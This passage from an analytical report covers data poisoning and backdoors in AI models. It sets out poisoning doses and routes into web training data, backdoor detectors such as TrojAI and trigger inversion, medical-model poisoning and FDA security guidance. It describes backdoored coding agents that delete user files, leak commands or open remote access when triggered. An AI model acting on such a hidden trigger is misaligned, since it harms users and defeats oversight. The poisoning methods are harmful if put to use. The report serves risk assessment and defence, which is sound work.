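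This attack needed far more than 250 documents. A 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250, the success rate was zero at every model size they tried. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. The number of documents did not determine the success rate by itself. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates from the smallest model to the largest were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and chance plays a large part, since three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.1% gave results between 3.8% and 20%. Even with this variation, the results do not support the claim that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor that makes an agent act.

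In two other experiments from 2026, clean training removed more of the effect of poisoning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A later round of clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched the backdoor off. The same kind of training had hardly any effect in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

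In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted opinions, such as a preference for one car maker over another, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept more of the bias, with the difference falling from 18.6 points to 7.4.

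Fine-tuning removed more of the planted behaviour from larger models in one study, but less in the other. This may be because the studies planted different behaviours. Ordinary fine-tuning may correct a biased opinion, which can show in any conversation on the subject, but it may not remove the response to a rare trigger, because clean training data contains few or no examples of the trigger. Neither trend is a reliable guide to models a hundred times larger.

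### Larger models and cleaner data

Larger models seem to learn from poisoned data faster. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that its attack made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and Pelrine, 2024) compared 24 models and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026).

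This may help to explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn something. If the two effects roughly cancel out, the number stays the same. Because a larger model needs fewer examples, a small model is a poor stand-in for it, and a test on the small model may understate the risk.

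Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through such unrelated data, but a copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these lists added, the copy gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

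In a second version, the team kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The success rate was zero with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were.

The likely reason is that in the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a series of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together. Training cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to settle on the task. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

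L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, values the team chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03. This matches the team's finding that the German answers disappeared when it replaced the clean lists with general instructions.

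The effect also appeared outside number lists, in a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits, where a white patch marked the poisoned examples. The patch triggered the poisoned behavior on 9.8% of digits of other kinds, and that share rose to 60.5% after the team added clean digits. All of these experiments used small models, and the language experiments covered only fine-tuning, so it is still unknown whether the effect occurs in pre-training.

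Assessors therefore have to test poison together with the kind of clean data that the developer will really use. A lender might fine-tune a model on loan files from twenty branches, one of which has a dishonest manager. Even if the lender tests that branch's files separately and finds nothing, those files could still create a backdoor when combined with files from the other nineteen.

### Getting documents into a training set

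The experiments assume that the poison is already in the training data. The likelihood of an attack also depends heavily on whether an outsider can put it there.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues argued that attackers could feasibly poison training data collected from the web. Graf and colleagues describe two of the methods from that paper. Some public datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages, so an attacker can buy a lapsed address and put new content there. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data. According to Souly and colleagues, the 2023 paper estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical open training set, and far more than 250 documents.

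Graf and colleagues estimated the chances of someone who simply posts comments on web pages. They did not post anything on live sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and replaced real comments with poisoned ones. Then they ran the pages through the text extraction and filters of a newer version of Dolma. Three steps decide whether a comment gets in:

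3.4% (the page has comments) × 71.9% (the comment survives text extraction) × 5.5% (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned ones. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which is easy to automate.

The real number could be much higher, because moderators delete comments, websites block automated posting, and other developers filter differently. The comments in this test were also short, averaging 37.5 words, while the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 documents.

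The type of poison also affects how likely an attack is to succeed. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used in the 250-document experiment but preserved about two-thirds of the planted opinions. Online advertisements could not deliver the poison, because the crawler saves a version of the page without their text.

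Filters make the attack harder, but they have to be extremely good to rule out one that needs so few documents. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set would then have to plant 250,000, which is still only about 0.0004% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

### Known attempts

Few attempts to poison language models are publicly known. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. If the account is right, one person without inside access did what the experiments only simulate. But Banerjee and Aarne do not give a success rate or compare R1 with a model trained without the text. Hu and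 colleagues showed that their poison caused the behaviour by comparing the poisoned model with one trained without the poison.

*Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes Poison Fountain, an open campaign launched in January 2026. The campaign asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of poisoned data. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. At the launch, nobody knew how many sites would join or how easily AI companies could filter out the data.

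The campaign shows that some people have the motive and are willing to act on it. But its goal is general damage, so the results of Halder and colleagues are a better guide to its prospects than the 250-document result. The organisers would need to poison a noticeable share of all training data, which becomes harder as training sets grow.

Banerjee and Aarne also consider who might attack the most advanced models. They think governments are the most likely attackers, and rate company insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. They do not count ordinary criminals among the main suspects, because stealing data or demanding ransoms earns more for less effort. They do not estimate how often attacks would occur, and their ratings cover only attacks on the model itself. A fraudster who wants one loan approved has little reason to spend months poisoning a future model, since a false payslip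 might be enough.

### The cost of a realistic test

A direct test of pre-training poisoning requires at least two complete training runs, one with poison and one without. Hu and colleagues needed 16 high-end AI chips for four and a half days to pre-train a single model with 4 billion parameters. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens would need about 8,000 times as much, which would take the same chips almost a century. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, one run would cost about $41 million. Three runs with poison and three without, a modest number given how much Hu and colleagues' results varied, would cost about $250 million.

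Testers could save most of this money by tampering with a training run that the developer needs anyway, but that could ruin the product. Banerjee and Aarne, who want the US government to organise attack exercises at AI companies, advise against it for that reason. They suggest separate test systems with copies of the training process, but admit that these systems may not be realistic enough. On pre-training poisoning, they write that "we are uncertain how to red team such attacks", because the poison has to survive every later stage of training and a test that stops early cannot show whether the attack would have worked.

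Assessors can still test parts of the chain. They can put harmless marked documents through a developer's filters and count how many get through, without training anything. They can resume training from a saved point with poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, or poison the much cheaper fine-tuning stage. They can also search the finished model for backdoors, although they will not know what trigger to look for.

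A company that builds a hiring system on somebody else's language model can test its own fine-tuning data, but it usually has no access to the pre-training data or the filters. It has to rely on the model's developer for those, and should ask which poisoning tests the developer ran, how many documents the tests used, and whether the planted behaviour remained after the last stage of training.

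## Searching a finished model for hidden backdoors

A bank or hospital that buys a model usually receives a file of parameters. The buyer cannot repeat the training and often cannot see the training data. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger that activates a backdoor, so assessors use detectors that examine the model itself. To measure how well a detector works, they need models already known to be clean or backdoored. One team builds a set of both, and another team tries to tell them apart without being told which is which.

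### TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started such an exercise in 2020 and named it TrojAI, after "trojan", another word for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its rounds, each of which introduced a new kind of model or backdoor. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

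| Type of model | Number built |
|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as finding malware in PDF files | 2,568 |
| Agents that learn by trial and error | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

In a typical detection round, the builders published some labelled models for the competing teams to learn from and kept the others secret. Teams sent in their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection so that the teams could not inspect the secret models by hand. But teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and improve their score by trial and error, so NIST kept a third set of models to check for this. Later rounds published fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

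Each detector estimated every model's probability of having a backdoor. NIST first scored these estimates with cross entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. For a clean model, an estimate of 90% receives a penalty of 2.3 and an estimate of 99.9% receives 6.9, although both wrongly label the model as backdoored. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme estimates. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

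A detector's average score can hide a serious weakness. The builders tested an existing detector while preparing a round on models that examine Android apps. It scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on backdoors made by one of the methods, which is not much better than guessing. NIST warns on its results page that the scores apply only to the tested models and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

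### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as models grew. NIST gives the example of a traffic-sign model that has learned from a few doctored pictures to read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. An assessor who knows nothing about the yellow square could search for it like this:

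1. Pick one possible answer, such as "speed limit", and collect ordinary pictures of other signs.
2. Add a random patch to the pictures and calculate how to change it so that the model moves towards "speed limit".
3. Repeat the adjustment until the model gives that answer for nearly every picture, while keeping the patch as small as possible.
4. Do the same for every other answer and compare the patches.

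Forcing a clean model to give the same answer on every input usually takes a large patch. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, the assessor has probably found a trigger.

The search fails when the trigger does not fit its assumptions. Some TrojAI backdoors responded to a colour filter over the whole picture, which no small patch can imitate. Others worked on only one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. With 40 kinds of sign, checking every combination of true sign and false answer takes 1,560 searches instead of 40. Triggers in text are even harder to find, because words cannot change gradually as pixels can. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

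The search also produces false alarms, which Reese and colleagues call a major issue throughout the programme. A model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may label any grassy image "cow", and the search will find this shortcut as well as planted triggers. To limit false alarms, the builders made their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial inputs as they reasonably could. They left out another 28,235 models, some because their accuracy was too low. A buyer's model may be less carefully made, so a detector could raise more false alarms on it than in the competition.

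### Analysing the weights

Weight analysis examines only a model's parameters, or weights, without running the model. The assessor starts with a reference set of similar models, some clean and some backdoored. For each layer of each model, a program calculates summary figures such as the largest weight, the average weight and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. The assessor then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups by these figures and applies it to the suspect model.

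Comparing a suspect model's weights with those of clean reference models is fast and worked best on small models. In a large model, the traces of a backdoor are hard to find among billions of other weights. The method also depends on the choice of reference models, because two clean models trained from different random starting points can have very different weights, which makes a backdoor hard to pick out. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known clean one, the assessor can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine only the changes.

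Detectors built for one field often failed in another, and teams had to work hard to adapt them. The language-model results also rest on very few models. One of the two detection rounds had only 12 secret models, so one wrong verdict changed the share of correct answers by about eight percentage points.

### Language models

In that small round, the builders used fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" as triggers. The models had seen these phrases so often during poisoning that they completed them when given the first word, which made the backdoors easy to find. The builders then designed a subtler backdoor whose trigger made the model answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product.

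Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses the same tendency to memorise. Its scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, and a backdoored model often responds with fragments of its poisoned training data. The scanner picks out suspicious strings and tests each one, without the assessor needing to know what the backdoor does. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable. Even an incomplete copy of the trigger often works.

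According to AI News, the researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model offered only as an online service. It also has more difficulty when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code.

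A trigger can be a subject or a tone instead of a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The paper did not run the whole scanner, but it tested the idea behind it by letting the model write freely 512 times. Only one of the texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

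Once assessors know the trigger, they can study the backdoor much more closely. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris planted triggers that made two language models switch from English to French or German. They found internal features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not always control the response, so switching them off may leave the backdoor working.

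An attacker with access to a model's stored weights can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes giving an agent a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection required comparison with the original weights. The edits made large changes to a few weights, unlike fine-tuning, which makes small changes to many. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

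### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

Developers often publish checkpoints, saved copies of a trained model, for anyone to download and fine-tune. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's programs. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, measured how well such an attack works. The team fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to take a harmful action when a trigger appeared in something the agent read while working. Depending on the version, the agent deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or let an outsider connect to the computer.

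The attack needed much more poisoned data than the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. The team started with about 2,400 clean examples. When the poisoned examples numbered up to 10% of this, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never in unfamiliar software projects. At 25%, the average success rate in unfamiliar projects was between 33% and 63%, and at 50% it was between 84% and 95%. A backdoor that often works on familiar tasks can therefore be less dangerous elsewhere. However, the attacker in this study controls the whole fine-tuning process, so they can easily use a large share of poisoned data.

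Poisoning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have warned a buyer. The team then briefly trained them further on clean tasks. Poisoning had lowered the smaller model's score on a test of terminal tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%. The further training raised it to 35.6%, above the original, but the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. The larger model recovered less. Its score on a test of real software repairs fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there, mostly because it ran out of time on more tasks. A buyer who compared it with the original would have noticed a difference but might not have suspected a backdoor.

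The results also depended on the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer. The smaller model's backdoor, planted using examples from Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded in 97% of trials in Claude Code, 74% in a harness called Pi and 37% in OpenAI's Codex. Assessors should therefore test a model in the harness its users will have. They should also read the model's written reasoning, because the backdoored models mentioned the trigger in theirs before acting. Versions trained without this step almost never carried out the attack in unfamiliar projects. A monitor that reads the reasoning might have stopped the attack, although a larger model may not need to mention the trigger.

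In 11 of the 12 main combinations of model, attack and poison level, the team saw no backdoor activate without its trigger in unfamiliar projects. Running the agent on normal work for longer would probably not have exposed the backdoors.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are correct.

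The same detector looks very different when backdoors are common:

| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are correct | Models that pass but have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 2, as in TrojAI | 95% | 1 in 10 or 11 |

ROC-AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common backdoors are. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, at least half of the detector's alarms will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than about 0.09% of clean models. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is that low, testers would need to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%.

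An alarm is still a good reason to look further. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, a model that both flag has about a 24% chance of containing a backdoor. But the two may share mistakes, since a shortcut such as recognizing cows by the grass around them could set off both. Some of these false alarms are worth acting on anyway, because an attacker can exploit a shortcut that nobody planted.

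Even when the alarm is correct, the buyer may have to discard the model. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the fraction of the attack's success it eliminated by the fraction of the model's normal ability it preserved. A repair that halves the attack's success rate and keeps 96% of the model's ability scores 0.48. The best published score for language models was 0.52.

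### What a clean result is worth

With the figures above, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. This assumes that the detector catches 90% of the backdoors that attackers really use. An attacker with access to the detector can keep changing a backdoor until it passes. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, an open contest, had a separate track for backdoors designed to evade detection. If the detector catches only 20% of such backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200.

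Comparing a model with its original weights gives stronger evidence, but only about changes made after the original. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pre-training would be in both copies, so the comparison would not reveal them. A lender that fine-tunes someone else's model can still use the comparison to check for tampering in its own systems.

If a scan finds no backdoor, the regulator should ask which kinds of backdoor the detector has found before, in what sizes of model, and how many clean models it has wrongly flagged. The supplier should also show that the scanned file is identical to the one in use, for example with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The likelihood of an attack also depends on the chance that somebody who knows the trigger will get it into the model's input, which a scan cannot measure. If a hiring system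 reads CVs from the public, anyone who knows the trigger can include it in a job application.

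## Medical AI and a regulator that rejects probability estimates

Poisoned training data can make a model harmful without any trigger. In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which they planted false medical information in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate with AI, and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

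The 4.8% figure could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If 10% of a clean model's answers were harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would raise the share to about 10.5%, and an increase of 4.8 points would raise it to 14.8%.

The 0.001% figure also understates the false articles' share of the text about vaccines, because very little of the other training data covers the subject. If vaccines took up 0.01% of the training data, the false articles would be about a tenth of the text on the subject. Corrupting what a model learns about a rare disease might take far fewer articles.

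The $5 covers only writing the articles. The team put them straight into the dataset, so it did not test whether a web crawler would collect them or a developer's filters would remove them. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, says an attacker might try to get fake articles into training data by hiding them in the invisible code of web pages. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, most of the comments never reached the training data.

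The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical language models, so a hospital comparing scores would not have detected the poisoning. The scores probably matched because the benchmarks cover medicine broadly and the misinformation affected only a small part of it.

The team also built a check that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. It works with any model and runs on ordinary computers. A hospital would still need to know how often it flags correct answers, since doctors tend to ignore warnings when many are false.

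### Backdoors in clinical models

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes BadCLM, an attack on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die during their stay. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training records and changes their labels to the desired prediction. The model behaved normally on ordinary records, but the attack succeeded 90% of the time when the trigger was present. If a hospital used these predictions to decide whom to monitor closely, a patient wrongly rated low risk could miss that monitoring. However, the attacker needs access to both the training data and, later, the patient's record.

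*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, an analysis of earlier experiments, puts the number of poisoned images needed for a backdoor at about 200 to 400, whether the training set holds 10,000 images or a million. It attributes this to repetition. Training usually goes through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images are used 750 to 1,250 times in total. One hospital employee could add 250 images over a few weeks or months. The analysis goes too far in treating 200 to 400 as a general rule, since Hu and colleagues and Syros and colleagues needed more poisoned examples for their backdoors in agents.

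An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a medical AI system without changing the model itself. *BAPLe++* (2026) considers large medical models that a hospital adapts to a task by adding a learned prompt, a small set of values that steers the model while its weights stay fixed. The attacker offers to train this prompt as a service, or publishes a poisoned one for others to download. Comparing the model's weights with the original would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the prompt, so the hospital also has to check where the prompt came from.

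### What a manufacturer submits

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most new higher-risk medical devices, including those that use AI, can go on sale. Its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, sets out the evidence about attacks that the agency wants from manufacturers. They can take another approach if it satisfies the law. The law requires security information for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this broadly to include devices that can connect by accident.

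Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves urgent cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. The company retrains the model every year on images from partner hospitals.

The company begins with a threat model of the whole system, including suppliers, updates and the hospital network. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker already controls that network and can alter, block or resend data. For this product, the threat model would also have to include the partner hospitals, because they supply the training images.

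The company then scores each risk before and after applying its controls. It has to explain its scoring method and state its acceptance criteria, but the guidance does not prescribe a scale or a passing score. In this invented example, the company rates exploitability from 1 (very hard) to 5 (easy). It accepts no rating above 2 for a weakness that could seriously injure a patient.

| Weakness | Control | Before | After |
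|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at a partner hospital can add mislabelled training images. | A second radiologist checks the labels. | 4 | 2 |
| Someone on the network can alter an X-ray before the software reads it. | The scanner signs each image digitally. | 5 | 1 |
| A crafted image can hide a collapsed lung from the model. | The company uses adversarial training. | 4 | 3 |

The crafted image does not meet the criterion, so the company needs another control. It could, for example, guarantee that a radiologist reads every X-ray within an hour, whatever the software decides. This would limit the injury, so the company could argue that the stricter criterion no longer applies, even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

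Tests have to support the scores in the last column. The company tests each control, feeds the software malformed input, scans for known flaws and commissions a penetration test. The penetration test report should state who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, what they tested, how long they took, and their methods and findings. A reviewer can then see if the testers had only two days or never looked at the training data. If an outside firm did the work, the FDA wants the original report. The company must also explain any decision not to fix a finding or to fix it later.

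If a penetration tester exploits a weakness, the FDA presumes that attackers will be able to exploit it more easily as the device ages. Attack tools improve and spread, while a device already in hospitals is harder to fix. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a low rating just because the attack took a specialist three weeks. The agency also recommends repeating security tests after release, for example every year.

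The presumption suits crafted images well but needs some adjustment for data poisoning, because nobody can poison the training data of a finished version. However, more people may learn the trigger of an existing backdoor over time, and each retraining gives attackers a new opportunity.

### The draft on AI-enabled devices

The February guidance covers all kinds of devices and barely addresses trained models. An FDA draft from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices is more specific. It lists data poisoning, model evasion, model theft and data leaks as risks, and mentions backdoors that trigger biased behaviour. It recommends that manufacturers explain how their security testing suits the model's risks, and that they do at least penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed input.

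Neither test is likely to find a backdoor. Malformed input will almost never contain the trigger, and penetration testers usually look for ways into the software. The draft's minimum does not include a simulated poisoning attack, although one would be much cheaper for an X-ray classifier than for a large language model. The company in the example could add 50, 100, 200 and 400 poisoned images in separate trials and compare the number needed to create a backdoor with the number that one partner hospital could realistically slip in.

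The draft suggests defending against poisoning by checking and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, using cryptographic hashes and applying adversarial training. A hash reveals changes made after it was calculated, but not a false label that was already in the data. Human review also has limits. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral students in medicine looked for planted texts in sets of 200. The planted texts were meant for a library that a medical model consults, not for its training data, but reviewing training text would be a similar task.

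With two planted texts in the set, the students' average F1 score was 0.087. F1 combines the share of planted texts found with the share of flagged texts that were planted. A reader who flagged 21 texts and caught one of the two planted ones would get the same score. With 20 planted texts, the average rose to 0.486. Two students are too few to predict how specialists would do, but a manufacturer who lists "expert review" as a control should test it with planted examples.

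The FDA had still not finalised the draft in October 2026. The draft was on the agency's second-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027. Two large trade associations objected that the draft partly repeats existing guidance, according to McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*.

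The draft may already be affecting reviews. In Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, lawyers who work on device submissions describe a dramatic increase in the agency's questions about AI security, including data poisoning, though they give no counts. Some questions were about products with no internet connection and only a USB port. The lawyers link the increase to the draft and to a report from AAMI, a medical device standards body. The FDA has recognised the report, which lists 15 types of threat to machine learning.

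Alber and colleagues worried about chatbots that give medical advice. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks before and after sale. The agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include draft guidance on these devices.

### The argument against probability

The EU AI Act defines risk by probability and severity. The FDA's February guidance takes a different view of security risks, stating that "it is not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood" of an incident from historical data or modelling. Its argument has four steps:

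1. Security failures can be deliberate or accidental.
2. Security risks are therefore difficult to predict.
3. Nobody can therefore quantify their likelihood from past data or models.
4. Manufacturers should therefore assess exploitability instead.

The premise is true, but only deliberate failures support the argument, because manufacturers routinely estimate the probability of accidental ones when they assess safety. The guidance explains well why an attacker makes a difference. A software fault may occur so rarely in normal use that a manufacturer can reasonably leave it unfixed, but an attacker may learn to trigger it continuously. If one X-ray in a million triggers a fault, a hospital that takes 100,000 a year will see it about once a decade, while someone who can reproduce that X-ray can trigger the fault every day.

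Attacks on a new device are also hard to predict because the device has no history and a single published method can quickly change the number of attempts. Every copy may share the same weakness, so failures may not be independent. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 bedside monitors, and each has a 0.01% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about one fails each year and a nurse replaces it. If there is instead a 0.01% chance each year that an attacker disables all of them together, the average is still one failure a year, but it is a poor guide to the risk because hospitals could lose all 10,000 monitors at once. The FDA asks manufacturers to analyse attacks that could harm many patients at once.

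People can still estimate the likelihood of an attack. Insurers set premiums for burglary, which is also deliberate. ID.me counted attempts to fool its identity checks, and in Murray and colleagues' method, experts give ranges when they have no such counts. A range from one attack in ten years to one in a thousand years is still an estimate, although a manufacturer may not be able to do much with it. The FDA's claim would be easier to defend if it were only that nobody can give a precise and reliable figure for a new device.

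The agency itself uses historical data to judge what attackers are likely to do. It wants manufacturers to design out every weakness in a US government catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, because attackers are already using them.

#### Easy for whom?

The best objection is to the move to exploitability, because how easy an attack is depends on who is trying. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) maps attacks on a health care system built around a language model. It lists conditions for poisoning such as access to the training data, a scheduled retraining or a lack of filtering. An employee at a partner hospital may already have access to the data, while an outsider would have to break in.

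In the X-ray example, mislabelled training images received a 4 and altered X-rays a 5 before controls. For a radiographer at a partner hospital, mislabelling images might be a 5 and tampering with network traffic a 2. For a criminal who has broken into the network of a hospital that supplies no training data, mislabelling might be a 1 and tampering a 5. The company has to choose which attacker to rate based on who it thinks might attack. Carmakers who rate attacks by the effort they require face the same problem.

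Ranking weaknesses by exploitability also tacitly assumes that attackers don't try the less exploitable ones much more often. Suppose attacks on weakness A succeed 40% of the time and attacks on weakness B succeed 20% of the time. A leads to more incidents only if attackers try B less than twice as often as A. With one attempt a year on A and ten on B, A would cause an average of 0.4 incidents a year and B would cause 2. If each incident does equal harm, a manufacturer who deals with A first is addressing the smaller problem.

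The FDA's partial answer is that, before sale, a manufacturer may assume the worst case and add controls to match, so it doesn't have to guess who will attack. If both weaknesses have cheap fixes, the manufacturer can fix both and the order hardly matters. This works well for a missing password check but less well for trained models, because many of their weaknesses have no complete fix and some risk will remain. The worst case for poisoning is an attacker who controls all the training data, and no model could pass a test on that assumption. The manufacturer therefore has to assume a weaker attacker, and needs some reason to think that stronger ones are improbable.

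The manufacturer also needs probability estimates when it transfers security risks into its safety assessment, as the FDA recommends. One solution is to treat the attack as certain and estimate only its consequences. For example, if an attacker hides a collapsed lung from the software, the hospital can use its own records to estimate how long the X-ray will go unread and how often such a delay injures a patient.

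The FDA's position is therefore stronger as a rule for approving devices than as a claim about what people can know. It stops a manufacturer from using a low probability that nobody can check to excuse a weakness that testers have exploited. But a hospital deciding which of several remaining weaknesses to deal with first still needs a rough idea of how often attackers will try each one. The manufacturer could give the hospital an estimated range, with reasons, and keep it out of the decision on whether the device passes. A company that also sells its device in the EU will need such an estimate anyway.

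## Face recognition and tests with fake faces

Face recognition is one of the few uses of AI for which outside laboratories routinely simulate attacks and apply fixed pass marks. A bank, for example, might verify a new customer's identity online by asking for a photograph of their passport and a selfie. One model, the matcher, checks whether the two faces belong to the same person. Another, the detector, checks whether the selfie shows a live face, because a fraudster could hold up a photograph of the passport's owner, play a video of them on a tablet or wear a mask of their face. Engineers call this a presentation attack, meaning an adversarial input that the attacker shows to the camera.

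### How a laboratory runs the test

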